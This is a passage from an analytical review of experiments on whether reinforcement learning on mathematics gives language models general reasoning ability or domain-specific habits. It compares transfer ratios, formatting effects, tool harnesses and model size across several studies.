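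The divergence between two domains is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why training on knowledge-intensive questions significantly improved mathematics while training on mathematics did not improve knowledge-intensive reasoning. It also cannot explain why knowledge training failed in its own domain, since the benchmarks there diverged from one another by 0.19 on average, only slightly more than the 0.15 among mathematics benchmarks. Similarity of steps may partly explain transfer, but three pairs of domains are too few to establish this.

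### Mathematics gains from almost any training

Two studies that trained on more kinds of checkable problem found an asymmetry that we would not expect from either a universal engine or a simple measure of similarity. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and reading tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, but performance on logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only after training on problems from the same domain.

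The study's proposed explanation is that the base model had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science during pretraining, so reinforcement learning on almost anything could draw out existing ability. This remains a hypothesis because the study did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained. Training on other domains readily improved results on easier mathematics and programming tests, but helped considerably less on AIME, a harder competition mathematics benchmark.

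Training on harder mathematics can reduce transfer. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced their full set of mathematics problems with a harder selection, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A general problem-solver should not get worse at easy programming tasks as it gets better at mathematics. However, the harder selection also raised the score on one difficult table-reading test by 3.5 points.

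In these results, performance on mathematics diverges most from performance on zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model that other developers trained with a focus on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME, while the model trained on all of Guru scored 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the Guru model scored 45.2%.

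A score this low is suspicious because the marking gave credit for partly correct solutions, and even random guesses would place some of the people in the right houses. On most puzzles, Open-Reasoner-Zero probably failed to produce a solution that the marking program could read, so the result is weaker evidence about its deductive ability than the gap of almost 45 points suggests.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found the same asymmetry after training Qwen3-4B-Base separately on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The logic domain used knights-and-knaves problems, in which the solver works out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The puzzle domain covered 36 other types. Because every model trained on the same number of problems, their gains can be compared as transfer ratios. Each entry below is the gain from training on that row's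 domain divided by the gain from training on the tested domain.

| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100% | 33% | 12% | 14% |
| Science | 81% | 100% | 5% | 9% |
| Logic | 94% | 49% | 100% | 13% |
| Puzzles | 71% | 68% | 17% | 100% |

Logic training, in which the model practiced spotting liars, raised its score on the MATH500 benchmark by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from mathematics training. But mathematics training raised its score on the logic test by only 9.0 points, compared with 76.6 from logic training.

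The high ratios for mathematics and science partly reflect a weak starting point. The scores come from the training logs, where the model began at about 40% on MATH500, although another study measured 71.6% for the same base model. On the science benchmark GPQA, it began at about 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give its answer in a form the grading program could read. Training in any domain can correct this formatting problem, and the higher score then looks like a transfer of scientific reasoning.

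The low ratios for logic are harder to explain by poor formatting. Missing knowledge, the usual defence of the engine hypothesis, cannot explain them, because a knights-and-knaves problem states everything the solver needs. The model still solved only 30.3% of these problems after training on mathematics, compared with 97.7% after training on the puzzles themselves. Training on the puzzles may have taught it a narrow procedure for solving them, which would make the ratio misleadingly low. But a general reasoning engine should have solved more than 30%, so the result is evidence against the idea that training on 5,000 mathematics problems gives a small model such an engine.

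The order of training also mattered. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on science and then on mathematics, its science score was 25.4%, compared with 38.3% after science alone and 40.8% after the opposite order. Competing habits would produce this interference, because later practice would displace what earlier practice had strengthened. Further training could also damage an engine shared by both domains, but mathematics training would be unlikely to do so if it exercised the same engine.

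Games provide a different kind of practice, since each action changes what the model sees next and its consequences may appear only much later. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games displayed as grids of text characters. They then tested it on problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks it had not trained on. It solved 63.48% of them, more than the original model or versions trained on mathematics or code.

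The games reward many different goals, so they are closer than mathematics to the varied problems that Wentworth expected to favour general components. The result fits his argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the games and Reasoning Gym's puzzles both call for habits, such as tracking positions on a grid, that competition mathematics seldom requires. In either case, the test shows transfer only to problems with known answers.

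### Transfer to open-ended conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison needed to distinguish the two hypotheses. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally differs from training on conversation in both its prompts and its reward. The paper varies the two separately, keeping the algorithm, the number of prompts (5,000) and the number of training steps the same. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from various, mostly scientific subjects, or open-ended user requests. The reward came from either a verifier that checked the final answer or a reward model.

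They tested the resulting models on two sets of open-ended requests. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses responses from an older version of GPT-4 for comparison. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base were as follows:

| Prompts and reward | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MATH500 (%) |
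|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| Mixed subjects, verifier | 35.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Open-ended chat, reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

The transfer ratio from mathematics to AlpacaEval is the gain from mathematics with a verifier divided by the gain from chat with a reward model:

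$$\frac{29.9-4.3}{61.2-4.3}=\frac{25.6}{56.9}\approx 0.45$$

The same calculation gives about 0.71 for Arena-Hard. The two ratios differ largely because a percentage-point gain means something different near 5% than in the middle of the range. Measuring gains in log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses, allows for this and gives ratios of 0.63 for AlpacaEval and 0.68 for Arena-Hard. On either scale, mathematics training brought a substantial part of the improvement that chat training did, but not all of it.

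These ratios are far above the 12% transfer from mathematics to logic in Yang and colleagues' figures, though both studies trained the same base model on 5,000 problems. Whether a task has an answer key evidently does not determine whether a skill transfers to it. The engine hypothesis predicted similar ratios for checkable and unverifiable tasks, but the ratios vary too much among checkable tasks to provide a single level for comparison.

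Most of the shortfall in conversation came from the prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the mathematics problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and then replacing those problems with open-ended requests added another 26.9. On the mixed subjects, the same change of reward added 12.7 points, presumably because correct responses to those questions can differ more in quality. The shortfall looks more like a limit on generality than on goal-neutrality, since lack of practice with conversation hurt performance more than training with a verifier did. But the experiment tests goal-neutrality only weakly, because changing the reward on a competition problem may hardly change the objective. As Yin and colleagues point out, a good reward model will usually score the correct solution higher.

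The transfer ratio is also uncertain because a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged every comparison, and the reward model was trained to predict human preferences. If both models favor the same features that have little to do with quality, chat training will have raised scores through those features. The gain in the denominator would then be too large, and the true transfer ratio would be higher than the measured one.

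Yin and colleagues repeated part of the judging with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gave much lower scores, but the chat-trained model was still well ahead on AlpacaEval, with 21.9% compared with 8.9% for the mathematics-trained model. They did not rejudge the base model, but even if it had scored zero, the mathematics-trained model's gain in percentage points would be at most 41% of the chat-trained model's. The chat-trained model also stayed ahead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. No human readers took part, so the two judges could still share a preference that people do not have.

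A more serious problem is that Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet been trained as an assistant. About a quarter of its responses on Arena-Hard reached the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to answer the request and stop.

Yin and colleagues also started instead from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%. The transfer ratio was 17%, and on Arena-Hard it was 6%. Mathematics training also added only 3.2 points on MATH500, so there was less to transfer. Still, these ratios are the better estimates for a model that people would use for advice, and they are about as low as Qwen's ratios for logic.

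More training on checkable problems did not appear to improve chat scores. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen base model on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. It scored slightly lower on MATH500, at 77.0%, so its chat scores are not a case of much stronger reasoning failing to transfer. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts was enough to reach 34.8% on AlpacaEval.

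If mathematics training builds a skill that is also useful in conversation, a model trained on mathematics first should benefit more from later chat training. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in this order. It scored 83.2% on MATH500, the highest of their models of that size, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, about the same as after chat training alone. On AlpacaEval it scored only 48.8%, compared with 61.2% after chat training alone. Adding mathematics training after chat training also lowered the AlpacaEval score, to 52.2%. These are single runs, but they suggest that some habits learned from mathematics make open-ended answers worse, as the heuristics hypothesis predicts.

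### Why training on chat improves mathematics

Chat training raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, about 93% of the 8.2-point gain from mathematics training. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics, and the reward model had no reference answers. This is hard to explain if mathematics training improves scores by building a reasoning engine. It is much easier to explain if the base model could already solve the additional problems some of the time, and almost any sensible reinforcement learning makes it do so more reliably.

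To use invented probabilities again, suppose a recovery of 90% or more has a probability of 0.1 if mathematics training builds the relevant skill and 0.6 if the skill was latent in the base model. Such a recovery would then favour latent skill by 6 to 1, but we still wouldn't know what the latent skill is. Pretraining could have left the model with a general search procedure that both kinds of training activate, or with a stock of mathematical habits that both make more frequent. The reverse transfer is therefore evidence against the version of the engine hypothesis in which mathematics training produces the engine, but it is little evidence against the version in which pretraining had already produced it.

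The 93% figure is also imprecise. The two trained models differ by three problems out of 500. When Yin and colleagues repeated another run with a different random seed, its MATH500 score changed by 2 points. A change of that size in the chat-trained model's score would lower the ratio to 68% or raise it to 117%. On AIME, which has much harder problems, chat training recovered only 61% of the gain. Training on mathematics evidently matters more for problems the base model seldom solves.

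Another possibility is that chat training included more practice in reasoning than its name suggests. Almost a quarter of its prompts concerned technology and computing, and one published example asks for a numerical problem with a step-by-step solution. A reward model that can detect careful work would reward it in such responses. Careful work on any subject, including mathematics, might then develop some general skill. Yin and colleagues examined the errors and found that most of the improvement on MATH500 came from better reasoning and little from tidier answers, which gives this explanation some support.

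But if any careful practice can build or switch on a reasoning engine, training on mathematics or science should also have helped with knights-and-knaves problems. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same base model, neither raised accuracy on them above about 30%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues hypothesise that training on almost anything can draw out a skill that pretraining supplied, but that a model has to practise the task itself if pretraining did not supply the skill. This fits both findings better than a latent engine, which would have to help with some tasks but, oddly, not others.

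### The dispute over frontier models

Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model for about three hours per run on eight processors, and no model trained in these studies had more than 32 billion parameters. Leading developers train much larger models for much longer, on a mixture of tasks they seldom disclose, and commentators disagree about whether the same limits apply to those models. Nathan Lambert, the first author of *Tulu 3*, argues that reasoning will generalise. The jump in AlpacaEval scores after mathematics training gives his view some support, because nothing in that training resembled a request for advice. The effect on the Llama model was much smaller, so his argument may apply less to systems that are already good assistants.

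In a reply to Anthropic in June 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that progress on unverifiable tasks follows a lower curve. This is consistent with both hypotheses. If models share an engine but lack the taste or knowledge that good writing requires, progress on essays could trail progress on proofs by a roughly constant delay. If progress depends on habits that developers reward directly, the gap should widen wherever they concentrate training on checkable work. The small experiments are not enough to distinguish a constant delay from a widening gap. In Yin and colleagues' mathematics run, the AlpacaEval score rose by 23 points during the first five passes through the problems and by less than 3 during the next ten, but the MATH500 score levelled off at about the same time.

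The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has raised a different obstacle: some tasks cannot be repeated at scale. Reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing many attempts, and no company can conduct the same merger a thousand times to see which negotiating tactics work. Some tasks without an answer key can still be repeated. A model can write a thousand versions of an essay and a reward model can score them all, which is why Yin and colleagues could do chat training with few more resources than mathematics training. Patel's obstacle would matter less for a goal-agnostic engine, which could learn to reason on tasks that are easy to repeat and then handle the merger with the relevant facts, than for a collection of heuristics, which would need practice on something much more like a merger.

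Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, emphasises how uneven current models' abilities are. Open-Reasoner-Zero's results on AIME and zebra puzzles are an extreme example, even allowing for probable problems with its output. We would expect such unevenness if models relied on many separately strengthened habits. But a person with excellent general judgement can also be poor at chess, so unevenness is only modest evidence against a reasoning engine unless the weak tasks require little special knowledge.

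Frontier models' improvement in writing or advice would be stronger evidence for Lambert's view if it came from training on mathematics and code. Developers also train these models on human preferences, so the models' performance on open-ended tasks cannot be attributed to reasoning training alone. Measuring a transfer ratio would require training two versions of the same frontier model with the same budget, one only on checkable problems and the other on open-ended tasks.

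## Dependence on the format and length of the output

Training makes a model's answers easier for a grading program to read and changes how much the model writes. Part of an apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore come from better formatting or longer output, and we don't need either a goal-agnostic reasoning engine or shared domain heuristics to explain that part.

Dependence on length does little by itself to distinguish a general reasoning engine from shared heuristics. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so any method with many steps needs many tokens. Suppose a model compares ten plans and spends 200 tokens on each. If we cut its token limit from 2,000 to 500, it can compare only two, and its accuracy will probably drop whether the plans came from a general search or from a stock of mathematical heuristics.

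A more informative test is whether the output gets longer as problems get harder. With a reasoning engine it should, even on problems that need more steps than any in training. Another test is to corrupt the intermediate steps, which should lead the model to wrong answers if it uses those steps.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, cite earlier findings that appear to be evidence against a reasoning engine. Reasoning models wrote too much on simple puzzles and failed on harder ones, and final answers often stayed the same after researchers corrupted or removed intermediate steps. On easy problems, the second finding does not count against an engine, because a model that can answer immediately does not depend on its written steps, whatever machinery it would use on a harder problem.

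### How much of the gain is formatting

Yin and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base on either checkable problems or chat, sorted its responses to MATH500 into three classes: correct answers, correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer, and faulty reasoning. The three shares add up to 100%, so any gain in accuracy must equal the combined fall in the two kinds of error. For mathematics training with a verifier, this gives

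$$\underbrace{79.8-71.6}_{\text{accuracy}}=\underbrace{(1.8-0.6)}_{\text{format}}+\underbrace{(26.6-19.6)}_{\text{reasoning}}=1.2+7.0$$

Formatting therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 8.2 points, or about 15%. The other kinds of training give similar figures:

| Prompts and reward | Correct (%) | Format errors (%) | Reasoning errors (%) | Share of gain from format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 1.8 | 26.6 | |
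| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 0.6 | 19.6 | 15% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 0.4 | 20.8 | 19% |
| Mixed subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 0.8 | 21.6 | 17% |
| Open-ended chat, reward model | 79.2 | 0.8 | 20.0 | 13% |

These percentages are imprecise, because 1.2 points is only six problems out of 500. But the untrained model made so few format errors that perfect formatting would have added at most 1.8 points. The category of reasoning errors is less clear-cut, because it presumably includes responses that were cut off before reaching an answer. The same untrained model often reached the length limit in conversation, so some of the 7 points may come from learning to finish in time.

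Repeated attempts give a second check. If the untrained model's only problem were erratic layout, some of its attempts would be readable by chance, and the gap would close as the number of attempts grew. On 90 AIME problems, the models that Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics, mixed subjects and chat all stayed ahead of the untrained model at every number of attempts up to 32. Training evidently improved more than presentation, as both hypotheses predict. The decomposition counts against a third explanation, that training teaches little except how to lay out an answer.

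Format and length are harder to separate from quality in open-ended conversation, because a judge may favor long responses with headings and lists. Arena-Hard's style control adjusts win rates for length and markdown formatting. This adjustment lowered the chat-trained model's score from 79.4% to 77.0% and the mathematics-trained model's from 64.2% to 62.8%. The gap between them shrank only from 15.2 points to 14.2, so these features explain little of the advantage of chat training. The adjustment cannot correct for features it does not measure, such as a confident tone.

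*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) separates output format from skill more clearly. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues made false statements by removing one condition from each of a set of true theorems. To disprove a statement, Qwen3-4B had to write one line of Python describing an object that met the remaining conditions but violated the conclusion. A program then checked the object. The model was trained first to imitate worked counterexamples and then with reinforcement learning.

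Imitation raised the share of responses in the required format from 45% to 100%, but raised the success rate at finding counterexamples only from 30% to 35%. Reinforcement learning then raised success to 50% while the format stayed almost perfect, so the model learned the format of a counterexample well before it became good at finding one.

Zouak and colleagues also tested every version on ordinary mathematics with the same prompt. The MATH500 score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning, but the first score was low largely because the original model did not follow the answer template. GSM8K is a better check because the original model already formatted its answers correctly on it. The GSM8K score was 83% for the original model, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning.

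Length could still explain some of that gain. In a separate test, the original model had to judge whether theorems were true, and it ran out of tokens before giving a verdict on 62% of them. If it also ran out on some GSM8K problems, finishing sooner would have raised the score.

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that rewards that do not track correctness can also raise scores in models with strong procedural habits. Such rewards cannot teach a model which answers are right, so they probably raise scores by making existing behaviour more frequent, which either hypothesis can explain.

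### The same problem in an unfamiliar form

If a model's skill depends on the problem rather than its presentation, the skill should persist when the length or notation changes. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles so they could control exactly what the models had seen. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model writes the result of each operation before its final answer.

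Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters. They tended to add or drop letters so that the working kept its usual length. Models trained on only one number of operations also failed when a puzzle needed a different number. The length of the working matched the training data instead of the problem, as we would expect from a habit.

The model could also get the answer right and the working wrong, or the reverse. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on two operations in one order and tested it on the opposite order, which gives the same result. In every case, the model gave the right answer but the wrong working. When the test instead used one operation twice, a combination left out of training, the working was always right but the answer was almost always wrong.

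Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the expected loss on test problems, the first term on the right is the average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ measures how far the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they do not overlap. Four-letter and five-letter strings do not overlap, so Δ is 1 and the right side is at least 2B. No loss can exceed B, so the bound is uninformative in this case. Failure on unfamiliar lengths is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not predict it, so the evidence for the claim has to come from the experiments.

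Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch on these puzzles alone. Wentworth's argument for an engine requires varied training, so a supporter of the engine hypothesis would not have expected one in these models. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same puzzles, and those results, which are more relevant, followed similar trends. But both models learned the puzzles by imitation, which in Huan and colleagues' experiments damaged abilities that reinforcement learning left intact.

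Random changes to a question hurt performance most when they affected the letters or the operations, and less when they affected the surrounding words. But replacing a letter in APPLE changes the problem itself, so these tests of format are less damaging than they first appear.

Switching to an unusual programming language changes the form more cleanly, because the task and the correct output stay the same. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Han, Pari and colleagues asked six models to do simple tasks in Brainfuck and Befunge. Brainfuck has eight commands, and its programs work by moving along a row of memory cells and changing their values by one at a time. Befunge arranges instructions on a grid. Each prompt explained the language and gave examples.

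Average accuracy was 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, the only reasoning model among the six, did much better than the others in Brainfuck, but it sorted five-element lists correctly only 1% of the time. Some of these figures are less reliable than others, because Han and colleagues used 100 sorting problems but only one Fibonacci problem in Befunge.

Stronger models did no better at first. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) posed 80 short programming problems in five unusual languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the unusual languages. An engine that has the algorithm and the language's manual should be able to write the program in that language, so this looks like strong evidence for heuristics.

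Tools changed the result almost completely. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models edit files, run their programs as often as they liked and make up to three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, had the following results in Brainfuck across the two studies:

| What the model could do | Problems solved out of 80 |
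|---|---|
| Write one program from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise it up to five times after seeing it run | 5 |
| Work as an agent with tools, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Work as an agent with tools, by any method | 79 |

The jump from 29 to 79 came from writing Python programs that generated Brainfuck, which nothing in the prompt suggested. On one easy problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a hand-written 1,884-byte program, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. The generator tracked the memory cells by name, whereas a model writing Brainfuck directly has to track its position in a long row of symbols.

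We would expect a general problem-solver to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one after the direct approach fails. But programmers also commonly generate code with scripts, so the heuristics hypothesis can explain this behavior as a habit learned in pretraining. The change from 2 problems to 79 mainly weakens the earlier evidence against an engine, because the model could evidently solve the problems but had difficulty writing long, fragile programs without help.

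Sharma and colleagues gave weaker models a written description of the generator strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description, but it solved 64 with a small library of working helper functions that contained no solutions. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the library, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. The description should have been enough if Sonnet had lacked only the idea. Its bottleneck was building the parts, and under the heuristics hypothesis, such specific skills should account for much of a model's competence.

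### Training on damaged reasoning

The content of the reasoning is easier to test in training data, where researchers can alter it freely. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics solutions written by a reasoning model. They then repeated the training with solutions damaged in various ways. The last column below compares each model's gain over the original model with the gain from undamaged solutions.

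| Training solutions | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 | |
| Undamaged | 66.3 | 100% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 | 78% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 55% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | none |
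| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 53.5 | none |
| All steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 | none |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and that its content has minimal impact. The claim about content is too strong. A drop of 3 or 4 points is a third or more of the gain from training on undamaged solutions, and when every digit was random, accuracy fell to 2.7%. The smaller differences in the table are unreliable because one of the four tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem on it shifts the average by 0.8 points.

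The effect of shuffling is much clearer, and it follows from both hypotheses. A search has to try something, check the result and turn back if the check fails, so demonstrations in the wrong order would teach it badly. Habits of checking and turning back depend on order in the same way. Either could also be learned from demonstrations with wrong digits, since a model that already knows arithmetic can learn when to check a sum from an example that contains a mistake.

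The experiment counts against the idea that length or a few stock phrases produce the improvement. After training on solutions with two-thirds of their steps missing, the model wrote nine times as much as the original model and used words such as "wait" 45 times as often, but was less accurate. Training on only the final explanation from each solution reduced accuracy further, so correct, orderly answers could not replace the exploration that came before them.

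These were demonstrations for a model to copy, and reinforcement learning might affect the same text differently. It rewards any output that reaches the answer, so a model that can do well without written working may stop producing it.

### Correct answers without the method

Alam and Rastogi saw this happen on one of two types of problem they gave to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first type was scheduling, where the model chooses as many non-overlapping activities as possible. In one example, the five activities run from 6:09 to 7:24, 7:13 to 8:23, 7:29 to 9:28, 8:24 to 10:18 and 4:48 to 6:14. A reliable method is to take the activity that ends first, discard those that overlap with it and repeat. In this example, it selects the fifth, second and fourth activities.

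In the second type of problem, the model had to find the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest series of rising numbers that keeps the original order. For 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, it is 335, 452, 606. Every problem had only one best solution, so Alam and Rastogi could check whether the model had found the right items as well as the right number of them. The test problems had lengths that did not occur in training.

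Alam and Rastogi first rewarded only the number. They tested the scheduling model by taking its most common response in 256 attempts. The number was right on about 68% of problems, up from 24%, and the full list was right on 34%, up from 0.4%. Although it was rewarded for counting, the model also became better at choosing, which they accept as an improvement in reasoning.

On subsequence problems, the same reward made the model abandon its chain of thought after a few updates and give short answers. It became better at stating the length of the subsequence but remained poor at finding the subsequence itself. A reasoning engine trained on these problems should have produced both. The heuristics hypothesis predicted a shortcut, because the length is a small whole number that a model can estimate from the general look of the data.

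When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the model for giving the exact list, the share of problems on which its most common list was right rose from about 8% to 42%. So, at least in this one small model, the choice of reward determined whether training strengthened a method or an estimate.

Their direct evidence for shortcuts is weaker. They tried to predict the model's numerical answers from simple features of each problem, such as how often the numbers rise. These features explained none of the variation in the original model's answers, but 74% to 87% after training. However, some of the features came from patience sorting, a correct method for this problem, so they would also closely predict the answers of a model that solved every problem properly.

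Another result shows how closely a skill can depend on its reward. Sorting activities by finishing time is the natural first step in scheduling, so Alam and Rastogi rewarded a model only for sorting. Its scheduling accuracy fell almost to zero because it gave the sorted list as its final answer. Ten updates did little lasting harm, but after 30 the model could not recover even when they restored the reward for the right number. The model might still have had a general ability to schedule, because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen that ability if every attempt ends in the same wrong answer and earns no reward.

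### Generality in the model or in the harness

The coding results suggested that a model can do much better with help from its harness, the program around it that chooses what text goes into each call and runs the code or tools the model requests. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that a good harness lets a model carry skills over from short tasks to long ones and from one domain to another.

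The main example is the Recursive Language Model, a harness that keeps a long document outside the model's context window. To classify thousands of short questions, the main model writes code that divides them into batches, sends each batch to a fresh copy of the model and combines the results. If the document becomes eight times as long, the same code makes eight times as many calls, but each call is still familiar to the model. Wentworth's search also solves a large problem by calling itself on smaller ones.

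Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With this harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance in training. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Strategies also carried over between subjects that needed the same division of labour, for example from finding passages with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

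Transfer was much weaker when the new tasks did not share that structure. The table shows average scores on eight harder benchmarks after reinforcement learning on either the original short tasks or synthetic tasks that imitated the benchmarks' structure.

| Model | No harness | Harness, no training | Harness, short tasks | Harness, tailored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
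| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.5 | 46.1 | 48.5 | 52.9 |

The harness alone lowered the weaker model's score by 7.3 points and raised the stronger model's by 15.6, so a harness does not supply generality to every model that uses it. Training on the short tasks brought the weaker model's score back only to its level without a harness, and added only 2.4 points to the stronger model's.

The tailored tasks worked better, but some of the generality came from their designer, another language model. Claude Opus 5.5 had seen separate examples from each benchmark and worked out how to divide the problems. A goal-agnostic reasoning engine should have found a suitable division itself, though Qwen3.8-27B already did this well enough to gain a lot from the harness before any of this training.

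There is other evidence that part of the skill lies outside the model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harness designed by automated search raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that were not used in the search. None of the models changed, so the improvement must have come from the harness.

The heuristics hypothesis also predicts that a model will apply a learned way of dividing problems even where it does not fit. Hurley (2026) tested this for the software company Braintrust in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*. The fine-tuned model never used the wrong method of combining results more often than the base model did. This is mild evidence against the prediction, at least for this kind of strategy.

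The separate roles of the model and the harness are clearest in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which joined four tasks into a chain where each correct answer unlocked the next task. After imitation training on tailored examples, a version of Qwen3.8-27B solved the individual tasks 97.5% of the time. If its chances on each were independent, it would finish about 0.975⁴, or 90%, of the chains, but it finished 55.2% because it worked through all four tasks in one growing record.

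Instructing the model to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the rate to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%. The harness already allowed this handoff, so the model had to learn to use it well through training. The same training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 19.3% to 9.9%, presumably because that model could not solve the individual tasks reliably.

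## Whether transfer grows with model size

The harness that helped one model hurt another, so how far a skill carries over depends partly on the model that uses it. Size is the easiest property to vary, because developers often release the same design in several sizes. Larger models often gain more from any training, so larger gains in other fields after mathematics training would not be enough to show that they contain more general problem-solving machinery. The engine hypothesis predicts that the transfer ratio, which is the gain in another field from mathematics training divided by the gain from training on that field, rises with model size.

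The invented figures below show why the ratio matters.

| Parameters | Logic gain from mathematics training | Logic gain from logic training | Difference | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 points | 10 points | 8 points | 0.2 |
| 8 billion | 4 points | 20 points | 16 points | 0.2 |
| 64 billion | 8 points | 40 points | 32 points | 0.2 |

Mathematics training yields a fifth of the gain from logic training at every model size. Because both gains quadruple with size, looking only at the gain from mathematics training would wrongly suggest that transfer quadruples, while looking at the difference between the two gains would wrongly suggest that larger models specialise more.

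A rising ratio would be only weak evidence for an engine, because larger models probably also have more habits. In the two-stage model described earlier, transfer grows if larger models represent related problems more similarly, even if the library of strategies is fixed. The ratio can also rise because its denominator shrinks, since a large model that already solves 95% of the logic problems has little to gain from practising them.

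A flat ratio across a wide range of sizes is stronger evidence, but which hypothesis it supports depends on its level. If small models already contain a compact engine, the ratio should be flat and close to 1. A ratio that stays near 0.2 while the parameter count grows 64-fold is harder to reconcile with an engine. But we would also expect some increase under the heuristics hypothesis, so even this result would favour heuristics only moderately, perhaps by 2 or 3 to 1.

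### Larger and smaller versions of released models

Hu and colleagues, who compared 18 trained models with their starting points, conclude that larger models do not generalise better. Their comparison covers nine models from four families, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they measured the gain in the domains it had trained on and the gain in the others. This is not the transfer ratio, because it compares gains on different tasks, but it should reveal any large trend. Subtracting the smallest model's gains from the largest model's in each family gives the following changes, in percentage points:

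| Family | Parameters | Change in gain, trained domains | Change in gain, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 1.5 to 14 billion | −6.5 | −9.7 |
| OREAL | 7 to 32 billion | +1.0 | −8.5 |
| Fino | 8 to 14 billion | +0.2 | +22.5 |
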